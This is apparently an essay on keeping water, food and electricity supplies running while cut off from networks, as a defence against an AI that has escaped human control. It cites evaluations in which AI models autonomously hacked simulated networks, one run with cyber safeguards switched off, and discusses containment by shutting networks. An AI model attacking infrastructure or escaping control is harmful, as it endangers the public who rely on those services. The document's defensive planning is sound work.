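Keeping an AI out of a connected plant has quickly become harder. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, its model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

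More recent evidence comes from the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

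According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that price, an attacker could try 100 similar networks for about $5,000. The conditions favoured the model, because no security team was watching, a setup error gave it a head start and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

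These tests involved attacks on software or across a network. They are strong evidence against relying on passwords and firewalls to protect a vital plant, but weak evidence about whether an AI could cross an air gap. They also suggest that it is risky to rely on a plant that is normally online and disconnects only in an emergency, since an intruder may already be inside by then.

### Could verified software replace isolation?

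If AI finds flaws in software so easily, defenders could try to prove that the flaws aren't there, using formal verification. In this method, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. The proof can cover every input within set limits, rather than only the inputs that somebody tests.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient. It describes how Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude proved that test programs built from the libraries would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Such proofs used to take experts years. This work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's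 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including some serious security flaws, as OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

These proofs are useful to a society worried about AI mainly because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. A separate proof checker accepts or rejects each one. People do have to trust the specification, which states exactly what the proof establishes, and the mathematical model of the computer. *AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents' roughly 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the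 processor, which a team of people could plausibly read.

The nearest software equivalent to physical separation is a verified kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program on a computer can access. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the security proofs for the seL4 kernel on AArch64, a widely used type of processor. If the proofs' assumptions hold, an attack on a less important program can't spread through the kernel to a critical one. In principle, a utility could run its remote link and its pump control on the same computer, and an intruder who took over the link still couldn't change the pump control.

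All of these proofs have gaps. Those for the 123 libraries cover programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor, and OpenNET notes that they leave out problems caused by faulty hardware. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the researchers believe is the first published proof to cover the running of a complete x86 program of its kind under Linux. Verifying everything in a waterworks would be a much larger task.

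Calling a program "verified" without naming the property that was proved is also misleading, as Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it does the right thing, and even famous verified systems have had bugs. A utility might prove that its controller always stops the pump when the sensor reads four metres. The tower will still overflow if someone tampers with the sensor so that it reads three, or persuades the operator to raise the limit to six.

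Verified software therefore makes the most sense as protection for plants that have to stay online, and as an extra layer inside isolated ones, where it could make an infected memory stick less dangerous. It can't replace the ability to run without a network, because if a government shuts down the networks to stop an AI, any controller that needs a server at head office will stop too, even if its software is flawless.

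## How much must keep running, and should the reserve stand idle or work every day?

Cutting power and networks to stop an AI would also stop much of farming and industry. How large a reserve must be therefore depends on what people would run short of, and for how long. Food is probably the biggest shortage. The best estimates of how much food the world would lose come from research on other disasters, much of it by people connected with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

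These researchers study what they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which a solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, an extreme pandemic or a coordinated cyberattack brings down electricity grids around the world. Gruetzemacher cites some of this work in the framework for loss of control. The comparison is imperfect, because a grid that a government deliberately switched off may still be intact and could restart much sooner than one with burnt-out transformers.

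### What happens to food when industry stops

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how far harvests would fall without industrial inputs. They studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. They fitted a regression to data from farmland around the world, relating yields of these crops to climate, soil, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then used the regression to predict yields with the industrial inputs removed.

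In the first year, farmers can still run their tractors, because the world's stored diesel is equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes' worth of oil products a year. But they have only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and they can't run powered irrigation pumps. From the second year, they have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide left, and they use cattle to pull their ploughs.

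| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Some heavily industrialised farming regions could lose up to 75%, while Africa, where farmers use fewer of these inputs, would lose about 26% on average. These losses are far outside modern experience. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, found that global declines of more than 5% were rare between 1961 and 2023.

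The regression is more believable for some inputs than for others. It predicts, for example, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues also had to leave out improved seed varieties for lack of data, and they think this makes their estimates of the losses too low.

Their diesel assumption is a problem for anyone planning a reserve, because if farms take 111 of the 147 million tonnes, only about a quarter remains for every other diesel engine in the world. The researchers set petrol aside for essential transport, but a hospital's diesel generator can't run on petrol.

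Countries that import food would depend on what others were still willing to sell. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the later-year yields to trade data for 2022 and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their imports of the four crops. The method cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, adds no new trading partners, and leaves out prices and the wider breakdown of industry.

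Governments might cut exports much more than the method implies. For example, a country might grow 100 million tonnes of wheat, eat 70 million and export the rest. If the harvest fell by 30%, exports would fall from 30 million tonnes to 21 million under the method, but a government that fed its own people first would export nothing.

Shorter outages look much more survivable. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, simulated how food supplies depend on the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and workers. They checked the simulation against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and applied it to the United States. If the grid recovered from a cyberattack within a few weeks or months, people would eat substantially less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone, provided people shared the food equitably.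 A year-long recovery could bring famine.

So a reserve for three months could consist largely of stocks, fuel and a fair way of sharing food. A reserve for several years would have to replace fertiliser and diesel, or help farmers manage without them. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues) argued that non-industrial methods could feed the whole population. A companion paper, *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), concluded that nearly everyone could have water, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term. Both conclusions assume good organisation, which a society fighting an AI may lack.

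### Sizing a reserve for one town

No town can store a replacement for the world's fertiliser industry, but it can work out what its own water and hospital would need. Suppose a town of 100,000 people wants to hold out for 90 days on diesel generators. At 50 litres of water a person a day, it has to pump 5,000 cubic metres daily. If each cubic metre takes 0.5 kWh, the pumps use 2,500 kWh a day. A generator that burns 0.27 litres of diesel per kWh would need:

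5,000 × 0.5 × 90 × 0.27 ≈ 61,000 litres

That is about two road tankers. A hospital that draws 1 MW around the clock uses 24,000 kWh a day, so its generator would need:

24,000 × 90 × 0.27 ≈ 583,000 litres

The hospital therefore needs nearly ten times as much fuel as the water supply for the whole town.

The assumptions are reasonable, but a planner would want to check each one locally. Fifty litres is the bottom of the World Health Organization's range for basic needs, and covers drinking, cooking and washing with little to spare. Aid agencies' emergency minimum is 15 litres. A 70% efficient pump uses about 0.4 kWh to lift a cubic metre of water by 100 metres, so 0.5 kWh suits a town with some hills and a simple treatment works. A town below its reservoir might need hardly any energy.

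The calculation also leaves out leaks and sewage. If a quarter of the water leaks from the pipes, the diesel needed rises to 81,000 litres, and pumping and treating the sewage could roughly double it.

The fuel figure applies to a generator running near full load. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, so a generator that burns 0.27 litres per kWh turns 37% of that energy into electricity. The pumps draw only 104 kW on average, so a town that ran them from a 1 MW generator would waste a lot of fuel. The hospital figure varies most, since 1 MW could be the load of a hospital with a few hundred beds or of the essential departments of a much larger one.

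Changing who gets what matters far more than correcting these details.

| What the town supplies for 90 days | Diesel in litres |
|---|---|
| Water at 15 litres a person a day | 18,000 |
| Water at 50 litres | 61,000 |
| Water at 300 litres, about normal for an American home | 365,000 |
| Hospital's most essential departments, at 200 kW | 117,000 |
| Whole hospital, at 1 MW | 583,000 |
| Electricity for 40,000 homes, at 10 kWh a day each | 9,720,000 |

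Keeping every home in a town supplied with power takes 160 times as much fuel as pumping water alone, and nobody would store that much. Powering only the water pumps and the hospital's essential departments takes about 178,000 litres, or five or six tankers, which looks achievable. But someone still has to decide, preferably before the crisis, whether to include the dialysis clinic, the bakery and the old people's home.

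American hospitals generally plan for 96 hours without outside help. Supplying 1 MW for that long takes about 26,000 litres of fuel, less than a twentieth of what 90 days would take. Existing emergency tanks would help, but they were not designed for a 90-day outage.

### The three-month target

Ninety days is close to an official target. The Australian Signals Directorate began its CI Fortify programme in October 2025. CISA launched an American version in May 2026, and WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) relayed the news to water utilities. The joint guidance on isolation followed on 28 July (CISA, 2026).

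The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to isolate their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, meaning those that keep people alive or support national security and economic stability. It also wants them to be able to rebuild those systems completely and quickly.

A utility can manage without its billing system for a week or two, but not for three months, so the longer period makes managers plan for losing it, Heidi Hutchison, an official at the Directorate, explained in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. Three months would also give them time to work out what to do if the crisis lasted six, though the figure is not a forecast of how long a crisis would last.

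The joint guidance has six planning steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that the service needs.
2. Identify critical customers, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and set a target for how much to supply them.
3. Group computers and networks by how vital they are and how exposed they are to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems and find the points where staff could cut it.
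5. Build separate networks and working cut-off points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step is the same choice that set the size of the town's diesel store. Operators express the target in physical units, such as megawatts or millions of gallons a day.

The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates a plan for isolating systems in stages with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its operational technology, then stops staff in its own offices from reaching it over the network. Next it cuts every link between operational technology and other systems. It then drops the less important links to neighbouring utilities, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Managers choose the trigger for each stage in advance and keep a paper copy of the plan.

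Cutting links in stages lets a company drop its least useful connections when a warning is weak and keep the valuable ones for longer. This suits a political crisis that worsens slowly. If the threat is an AI that could cross a network in minutes, the company might have to go through all five stages at once, or make the cuts in the early stages permanent.

A company that can't isolate its equipment may have to switch it off. In 2021 attackers broke into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, the largest American pipeline for refined fuel, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipe as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

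The American version also tells operators to plan for working without reliable telecommunications, internet, suppliers or service providers, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. In *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell points out that recovery procedures may themselves need a licensing server. A utility could find that a spare controller's software won't start until the manufacturer's computer approves it.

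### Where the guidance fits AI badly

A utility with equipment spread over a region may be unable to isolate it physically. If the utility owns its cables, it can dedicate some of the fibres to vital systems. Otherwise it has to rent lines from a telephone company, and the Directorate advises it to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything sent over them with dedicated devices.

Encryption does not help if the connection fails. On 8 July 2026, a nationwide failure at the Australian carrier Telstra interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in the state of Victoria, iTnews reported. A government that shut down networks to contain an AI would cause the same kind of disruption deliberately. Each site of a dispersed utility would need enough local control, or enough staff, to run on its own.

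The authorities wrote CI Fortify to defend against hostile states, and the Australian guidance names hacking groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called AI a primary concern behind the initiative, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*. But he was talking about how AI speeds up and changes attacks, and Hutchison about attackers who use AI; neither described an AI that had escaped human control.

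Much of the method still applies to an AI, but the three-month limit applies less well. A utility that isolates itself during a war can expect to reconnect eventually, whereas after a loss of control the old networks might never be safe to rejoin. The utility would then have three months to build an alternative.

There is little evidence that operators are preparing. The Directorate consulted industry for 12 months, but it has no power to enforce its advice, and Hutchison acknowledged that operators would probably face extra costs. In the United States, CISA offers assessments to help operators find obstacles to isolation, prioritising defence-related infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Andersen would not tell reporters how many assessments the agency had done. In September 2026, CISA said it would scale back services that support critical infrastructure after budget cuts (Alger, 2026,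 *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*).

Money for the food research is short too. ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 after a large reduction in funding from its main supporter.

### Idle plant compared with working plant

CI Fortify concerns working plant. The alternative is idle plant, such as a second set of pumps in a locked building.

| | Idle plant | Working plant that can disconnect |
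|---|---|---|
| Cost | The full price of equipment that produces nothing in normal times, plus storage and testing | Separate networks, spares and extra staff, for a plant that customers already pay for |
| Readiness | Doubtful without regular tests | Ordinary faults show up in daily use, but crews still have to practise running it isolated |
| Exposure before the crisis | Low, if nobody connects it | High, since an intruder may already be inside |
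| Decision in the crisis | Somebody must order it to start | Somebody must order it to disconnect, in time |

When reserve equipment is expensive, cost is a reason to use it every day rather than leave it idle. A second waterworks might cost as much as the first, and few towns would pay for one that stood idle. A spare generator big enough to run the pumps fits on a trailer, so keeping it idle is much easier to justify.

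Idle machines also develop faults that nobody notices. Engineers can estimate how much this matters. Suppose hidden faults appear at a rate of *λ* a year, and a crew tests the machine every *T* years and repairs whatever it finds. As long as *λT* is small, the machine will be out of order for roughly this fraction of the time:

*λT* / 2

With one hidden fault every five years on average, *λ* is 0.2 per year. A machine tested monthly is broken about 0.8% of the time, and one tested yearly about 10%. If nobody tests or repairs a machine for ten years, the chance that it has developed a fault is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The fault rate is invented, but government auditors have found neglected equipment among machine tools stored for war. Monthly tests also give the crew practice in starting the generator.

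Idle plant has a great advantage because nobody has to make a quick decision to protect it. A working plant is safe only if somebody cuts its network links before the attack arrives, and the person with that authority may have good reasons to wait. Suppose an attack would cost a water company $10 million and its customers another $90 million, and the company could be certain of preventing this damage by disconnecting, at a cost of $1 million. Disconnecting saves the company money only if the attack is more than 10% likely, but it is worthwhile for the town as a whole if the likelihood is above 1%.

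A government could close that gap by compensating operators for false alarms, or by deciding itself whether to disconnect. Compensation seems better for fast attacks, because a local operator can pull a cable sooner than a ministry can issue an order. A mistaken national order could also disconnect every utility at once.

Crews can sometimes manage without a rehearsed plan. During Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016, engineers isolated substations by hand, which iTnews describes as improvisation. This is encouraging, but the attackers were human and the grid's workers still knew how to operate it manually.

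A mixture is probably sensible for most towns. The waterworks runs every day and can disconnect from the network, while the generator, the spare controllers and a few simple pumps stay off it. The waterworks is still exposed until it disconnects.

### Can a plant connected until the last day be trusted?

Malware already in a plant's controller when the plant disconnects could start on a set date or when the connection is lost. It could also contain detailed information about the plant. Industroyer 2, which attackers used against Ukraine's grid in 2022, contained the exact settings of the substation it was meant to disrupt, according to the Australian Signals Directorate.

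Intruders can stay hidden for years. American officials first publicised the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon in 2023, and CISA later said the hackers had entered some victims' systems as early as 2019. According to The Record, researchers still report finding them in critical infrastructure after three years of work to remove them. The security expert Matthew Hartman told the outlet that evicting such hackers remains the aim but can't be the only strategy.

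Disconnecting a plant is therefore not enough reason to trust it, which is why the Directorate asks for the ability to rebuild. It lists the cases where isolation would not be enough: malicious code may act before or after the plant disconnects, the isolation may be incomplete, staff may doubt that they have removed the intruder, or the ordinary backups may be missing or corrupted. Operators should keep tested offline copies of firmware, settings and procedures, and store spare equipment where crews can reach it quickly.

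An offline copy can contain an intruder's changes if it was made after the break-in. If hackers entered a system in 2019 and defenders examined it in 2023, monthly backups going back one year would all date from after the break-in. Some of those copies could still be good, since Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen passwords and a pump's program might have been untouched. But a utility would want to keep some much older copies and change every password when it rebuilds, even though an old copy will lack recent repairs and adjustments.

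Simple equipment is much easier to check. A program that starts a pump when the water level is at two metres and stops it at four is short enough for an engineer to read on paper and type into a new controller. A large treatment works may have thousands of settings, too many to retype in an afternoon. If a town can afford to keep only part of its waterworks simple, it should probably choose the part that supplies its critical customers.

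The shipping company Maersk came close to having no usable copy. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attribute to the Russian military, spread through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program and then across company networks around the world. Maersk lost most of its computers within hours, as the journalist Andy Greenberg recounted in Wired the following year.

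Maersk had backups of many servers but could not find a backup of its domain controllers, the servers that recorded which people and machines could use the network. The company had about 150 domain controllers, which synced their data with each other so that any one could replace another that failed. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

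The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the office there had a British visa. An employee flew to Nigeria with the hard disk and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to England. That copy allowed Maersk to restore the rest of its network. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The attack still cost the company up to $300 million.

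The 149 other domain controllers had protected Maersk against broken machines, but they were all vulnerable to the same attack. The one offline copy was more useful than all of them, and the company had it by luck. Maersk also recovered while aeroplanes were flying, shops were selling computers and most other companies' networks still worked. A waterworks cut off by a worldwide shutdown would need its clean copy, and a machine to load it on, within driving distance.

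## How can electricity be supplied without networked control?

The simplest way to power a waterworks or hospital without networked control is a diesel generator beside the building, but the fuel runs out. With a small grid, a town can instead use electricity generated from a river or a stockpile of coal. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) notes that buildings that share generators also need much less generating capacity than buildings that each have their own, because their demand doesn't all peak at once. A reserve meant to last for many months would therefore probably benefit from a grid of some kind, but a grid needs constant control, much of which now runs over networks.

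Nearly all the evidence on doing without those networks comes from engineers preparing for storms, blackouts and human hackers.

### What a grid has to do every second

A grid stores almost no electricity, so its generators must produce what customers are using at that moment. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second (60 Hz), and conventional generators spin in step with it. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, every generator slows down and the frequency falls. A large change in frequency can ruin generators and transformers.

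The spinning machines themselves resist the change, because they give up stored energy as they slow. The frequency initially falls at this rate:

*f* × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the shortfall in power, *S* is the total rating of the generators, and *H* is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. Suppose a small grid has 100 MW of generators, an *H* of 4 seconds and a sudden shortfall of 10 MW. The frequency falls by 0.75 Hz a second. After 1.2 seconds it reaches 59.1 Hz, the point at which American substations typically start cutting customers off.

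A governor can react in time, though no crew could. In the oldest kind, weights on a spinning shaft swing outwards as the turbine speeds up and partly close its valve. When the turbine slows, the weights drop and the valve opens. Engineers commonly set governors so that a 5% fall in frequency would take a generator from no output to full output. In the example, the generators would make up the missing 10 MW and settle at 59.7 Hz, if they had enough spare capacity. An operator at a power station could then open a valve slightly further to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

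If the governors can't keep up, relays at the substations disconnect up to a quarter of the demand in stages. None of these three defences needs communications (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018, *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*). But the relays can't distinguish a hospital from a car park on the same circuit, so a town should find out beforehand which circuits they would cut.

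Short circuits leave even less time. Protective relays have to act within milliseconds, according to the security company Dragos (2021), so nobody could respond by hand. Electromechanical relays work without software. In one common design, a heavy current turns a metal disc until two contacts touch, which sends power from the substation's battery to open a circuit breaker. Newer relays are small computers that also work from measurements taken on site. Like the pump controller, they can run without a network link but may already have been tampered with.

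### Why a large grid still needs communications

A control centre normally chooses which generators run so that no line carries too much power. Without communications, each power station would respond only to the frequency, and some lines might be overloaded even if the frequency stayed steady.

Guttromson and colleagues simulated this for the grid that serves the western United States. They imagined losing all communications at four in the morning, when demand is lowest. By five in the afternoon, demand had nearly doubled, and operators at each station had raised their output whenever the frequency dropped. They tried 1,000 random combinations of generator output, varying each generator's by up to 15% either way while keeping total supply equal to demand.

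In some combinations, the flow on the lines from Oregon to California more than doubled. Relays would probably have disconnected those lines before they carried that much, pushing the power onto other lines and perhaps starting a cascade of failures. The calculation found no solution for about 13% of the combinations. That doesn't prove the grid would have collapsed in those cases, and the researchers say their simplified model can't settle the question.

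Large grids also rely on automatic schemes that act over long distances in a fraction of a second. In a second simulation, the grid suddenly lost 1,400 MW of generation in Arizona. One such scheme shut down 1,000 MW of generation on the Columbia River, far to the north, to stop replacement power from overloading the lines into California. Without the scheme, the flow on those lines exceeded their 4,300 MW limit. Operators who knew in advance that the scheme was unavailable would normally keep the flow 300 to 400 MW lower.

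Operators can therefore make a grid somewhat less dependent on networks by sending less power over long distances. Guttromson and colleagues recommend that operators keep an emergency schedule at each power station, staff all the major substations and agree beforehand on which customers to cut off. They think a grid could run securely with no communications at all, but say that building one to do so permanently would be unfeasibly expensive because it would need many more lines and power stations.

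Early grids avoided much of this problem by being small. In the 1920s, control centres telephoned orders to power stations, and most towns got their electricity from nearby generators.

### How to restart a grid by hand

After a total blackout, operators have to perform a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power. Most power stations need electricity to start their own pumps, fans and controls, so the first generator must start from its own source, such as a battery or a small diesel engine. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because they need little power to open a gate and let the water in.

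Before connecting this generator to anything, crews open circuit breakers to separate a small part of the grid. Otherwise the generator would have to supply every building still connected and would fail. The crews then energise a path to the next power station and connect enough load to keep the voltage and frequency steady. According to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), nuclear plants come first if no live grid is nearby, because they need power to shut down safely. Other power stations and the pumps that keep gas moving through pipelines also have high priority.

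The result is an island, a small grid that balances its own supply and demand. Operators add customers in steps, often following a rule of thumb that no step should exceed 5% of the generating capacity already running. With a 10 MW hydroelectric station, each step could be up to 0.5 MW. The hospital in the earlier example draws 1 MW, so it would take two steps, and the town's water pumps would fit easily into a third.

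Homes take longer to connect. Even at a modest ration of 10 kWh a day each, the town's 40,000 homes would need about 17 MW on average. With 20 MW of generators running, operators could add 1 MW of demand at a time. If each step took 15 minutes of telephone calls and meter readings, connecting all the homes would take more than four hours. It would probably take longer, because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all switch on together, so a street may briefly draw twice its usual power.

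Once two islands are stable, crews can join them. The voltages must match, and the two alternating currents must rise and fall almost exactly together. A synchroscope has a needle that makes one turn each time one island gains a full cycle on the other. If the frequencies differ by 0.05 Hz, the needle takes 20 seconds to go round, and a worker has about 1.1 seconds to close the breaker while the needle is within 10 degrees of the top. If they differ by 0.5 Hz, the worker has about a tenth of a second.

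Closing the breaker at the wrong moment can wreck a generator. In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. A simple electromechanical relay that keeps the breaker from closing until the generator and grid match can help prevent both a tired worker's mistake and that kind of attack.

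### People in place of SCADA

Control rooms normally use software called SCADA to monitor and operate distant equipment. The US energy regulator, FERC (2017), studied whether companies could restart a blacked-out grid without it. FERC worked with the body that sets grid reliability standards and visited eight organisations that run parts of the grid. All eight said they could carry out their restart plans without SCADA, though more slowly. Their self-starting generators didn't need it, and specially trained staff could join islands (separately powered sections of the grid) by hand.

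This is encouraging, but FERC had deliberately picked organisations it considered competent, and it relied on their own accounts. Most of them had never included a loss of SCADA in their restart exercises. Black starts are also hard to rehearse, since a full rehearsal would mean shutting down the grid.

Operating the grid manually takes many people. Field workers drive to substations, operate the breakers and report voltages to the control room. At some companies, staff called "pinners" track the grid with coloured pins on paper diagrams. Field crews generally work 12-hour shifts, and few substations have enough food, water or toilets for long stays. Everyone needs radios or telephones they can trust.

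Substation batteries may set the tightest deadline. They typically last at least eight hours, and once they run out, the relays can't open the breakers when there is a fault. Some of the companies had permanent generators at the substations they would need first. Others would have to bring portable ones, possibly through heavy traffic, since the blackout would also have put out the traffic lights.

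American utilities have been planning for about a decade to supply electricity without networked control. Their industry's security council, which includes chief executives, asked how companies could keep the power on if both their main and backup control systems failed. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), published by NATF, an association of companies that run high-voltage grids, calls the answer a "spare tire". NATF considered a failure that affected several regions for several days and identified 11 capabilities the companies would need. In a survey, some of these companies ranked voice communication with outsiders as the most important, voice communication with their own staff second, and sending people out to act as human sensors seventh.

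NATF warned that utilities couldn't run the grid this way indefinitely. The same people would have to read meters and repair equipment, and the grid would be less efficient and reliable.

This work became known as Supplemental Operating Strategies, or informally as the MacGyver Project, after an improvising television hero. In written testimony to the US Senate, NATF's president, Galloway (2018), used almost the same formal name for methods of coping with a broad loss of operators' tools. According to Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'*, the strategies focus on running the grid without its digital layer. Scott Aaronson, a senior official at the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Kauffman's colleagues that the country must keep the equipment needed to do this.

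A worker at a substation can open or close a circuit by turning a pistol grip handle, named for its shape. The handle is useful against an AI only if it is wired directly to the circuit breaker. If it sends a request to a digital relay instead, whoever controls the relay can ignore the request. A utility that wants this protection should therefore check how its handles are wired as well as how many it has.

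### The case for simpler controls

In 2015 Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman made the best-known argument for keeping non-networked equipment, in *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*. They observed that each major piece of grid equipment had acquired hundreds of digital devices, with parts from many suppliers and software that nobody fully understood. They argued that defenders can't be sure equipment this complex is free of hidden flaws, so its most vital parts should have a backup that nobody can reprogram, such as an analog device or a person.

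The paper, as quoted by E&E News, describes "Fred", a worker its authors remember, who slept at his substation with his dog and changed settings when somebody told him to. It suggests that utilities might need to hire people like him again for the most important sites.

The proposal is narrower than a return to the old grid. A comment submitted to the National Academies records draft policy language that Roxey later put forward. It would require the most critical equipment to have protection that engineers could show to be effective by deterministic methods. A float switch might pass such a test, though a large program usually couldn't, because an engineer can examine every way the switch could behave.

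Critics replied that utilities should focus on better software. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence would be "a step backward". Robert Lee, who helped investigate the 2015 attack in Ukraine, supported the idea of analog backups but told POWER that utilities would still need cybersecurity, because attackers can misuse a system's ordinary functions. The disagreement was partly about money, since a company with enough of it could do both.

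Krejsa (2025), in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, told Congress that the new digital equipment needed to meet AI's demand for electricity could either make the American grid more secure or merely cover up its weaknesses. For a utility worried about human hackers, good digital equipment may well be safer than neglected analog equipment. The case for simple equipment is stronger against an AI that can find flaws faster than people can repair them, at least for a few vital breakers and relays.

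As first proposed in Congress, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act would have provided $11.5 million for national laboratories to test analog and other non-digital controls and report back in two years. T&D World reported that the bill passed the Senate in June 2019 and a companion bill passed the House in July. Congress then included the programme in the annual defence act, which became law that December.

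The law set up a two-year pilot at the national laboratories, which utilities could join, and a working group to develop a national engineering strategy. It didn't require any utility to install analog controls. The programme's most visible result was the National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, which the Department of Energy published in 2022. The strategy encourages engineers to design equipment so that a hacked controller can do less damage, for example by adding a mechanical valve that limits pressure whatever the software does.

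### Ukraine and Plum Island

The bill's sponsors had in mind the attack of 23 December 2015, when hackers targeted three companies that distributed electricity in Ukraine. According to the National Academies, the hackers had been inside the system for nine months. They took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. FCW's *Is analog the answer for securing the grid?* (2016) reported that 225,000 people lost power, while E&E News counted nearly 250,000 homes and businesses.

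The hackers then erased software that the operators needed for a remote restart, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. But the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, so crews drove out, closed the open breakers by hand and restored power within six hours. More than two months later, workers still had to operate some of the breakers by hand.

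This is the best evidence that manual operation can defeat an attack on a grid's software, but it was a fairly easy test. The high-voltage grid that supplied the three companies stayed live, so the crews only had to reconnect customers, without a black start. The roads were open, and people who knew the substations were available. An AI that kept attacking could have prolonged the disruption, although it couldn't have reopened a breaker whose remote control the crew had disconnected.

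DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the RADICS programme to develop tools that could help restore power within seven days of a cyberattack too severe for utilities to handle. It tested them in exercises on Plum Island, a federal site off the end of Long Island in New York.

In November 2018, researchers, utility workers and members of the National Guard spent a week there trying to restart a small grid made of real substation equipment. In the scenario, the region had been without power for weeks and the backup batteries were dead. Participants had to start from a generator, energise one substation after another and get power to a critical site. Meanwhile, a team playing the attackers interfered with their equipment, so they couldn't assume their screens were accurate.

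The exercise combined a blacked-out grid with an active attacker, a combination Ukraine's crews never faced. However, RADICS mainly developed new digital tools, including an emergency communications network separate from the utilities' own, so it is weaker evidence that a grid can run without software. The exercise also used only a few substations on a government island, so it can't show whether thousands of crews could do the same across a country while their own families had no power.

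### What runs short

Solar farms and batteries may be the least suitable power sources for a grid without software. They produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current by switching it on and off thousands of times a second under a computer's control. Most inverters need a live grid to follow. Others can run without one and could help restart a dead grid (a black start), but they need software too. Even with a clean copy of that software, operators would still have to trust the computer running it.

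Inverters also make a grid's frequency change faster, because they have no heavy rotor to slow the change. If half the generators in the earlier example were replaced by solar panels with ordinary inverters, *H* for the whole grid would drop to 2 seconds, and the frequency would fall to 59.1 Hz in 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2. Governors designed for a slower grid might not respond in time. Batteries can respond quickly enough, but only if their software works.

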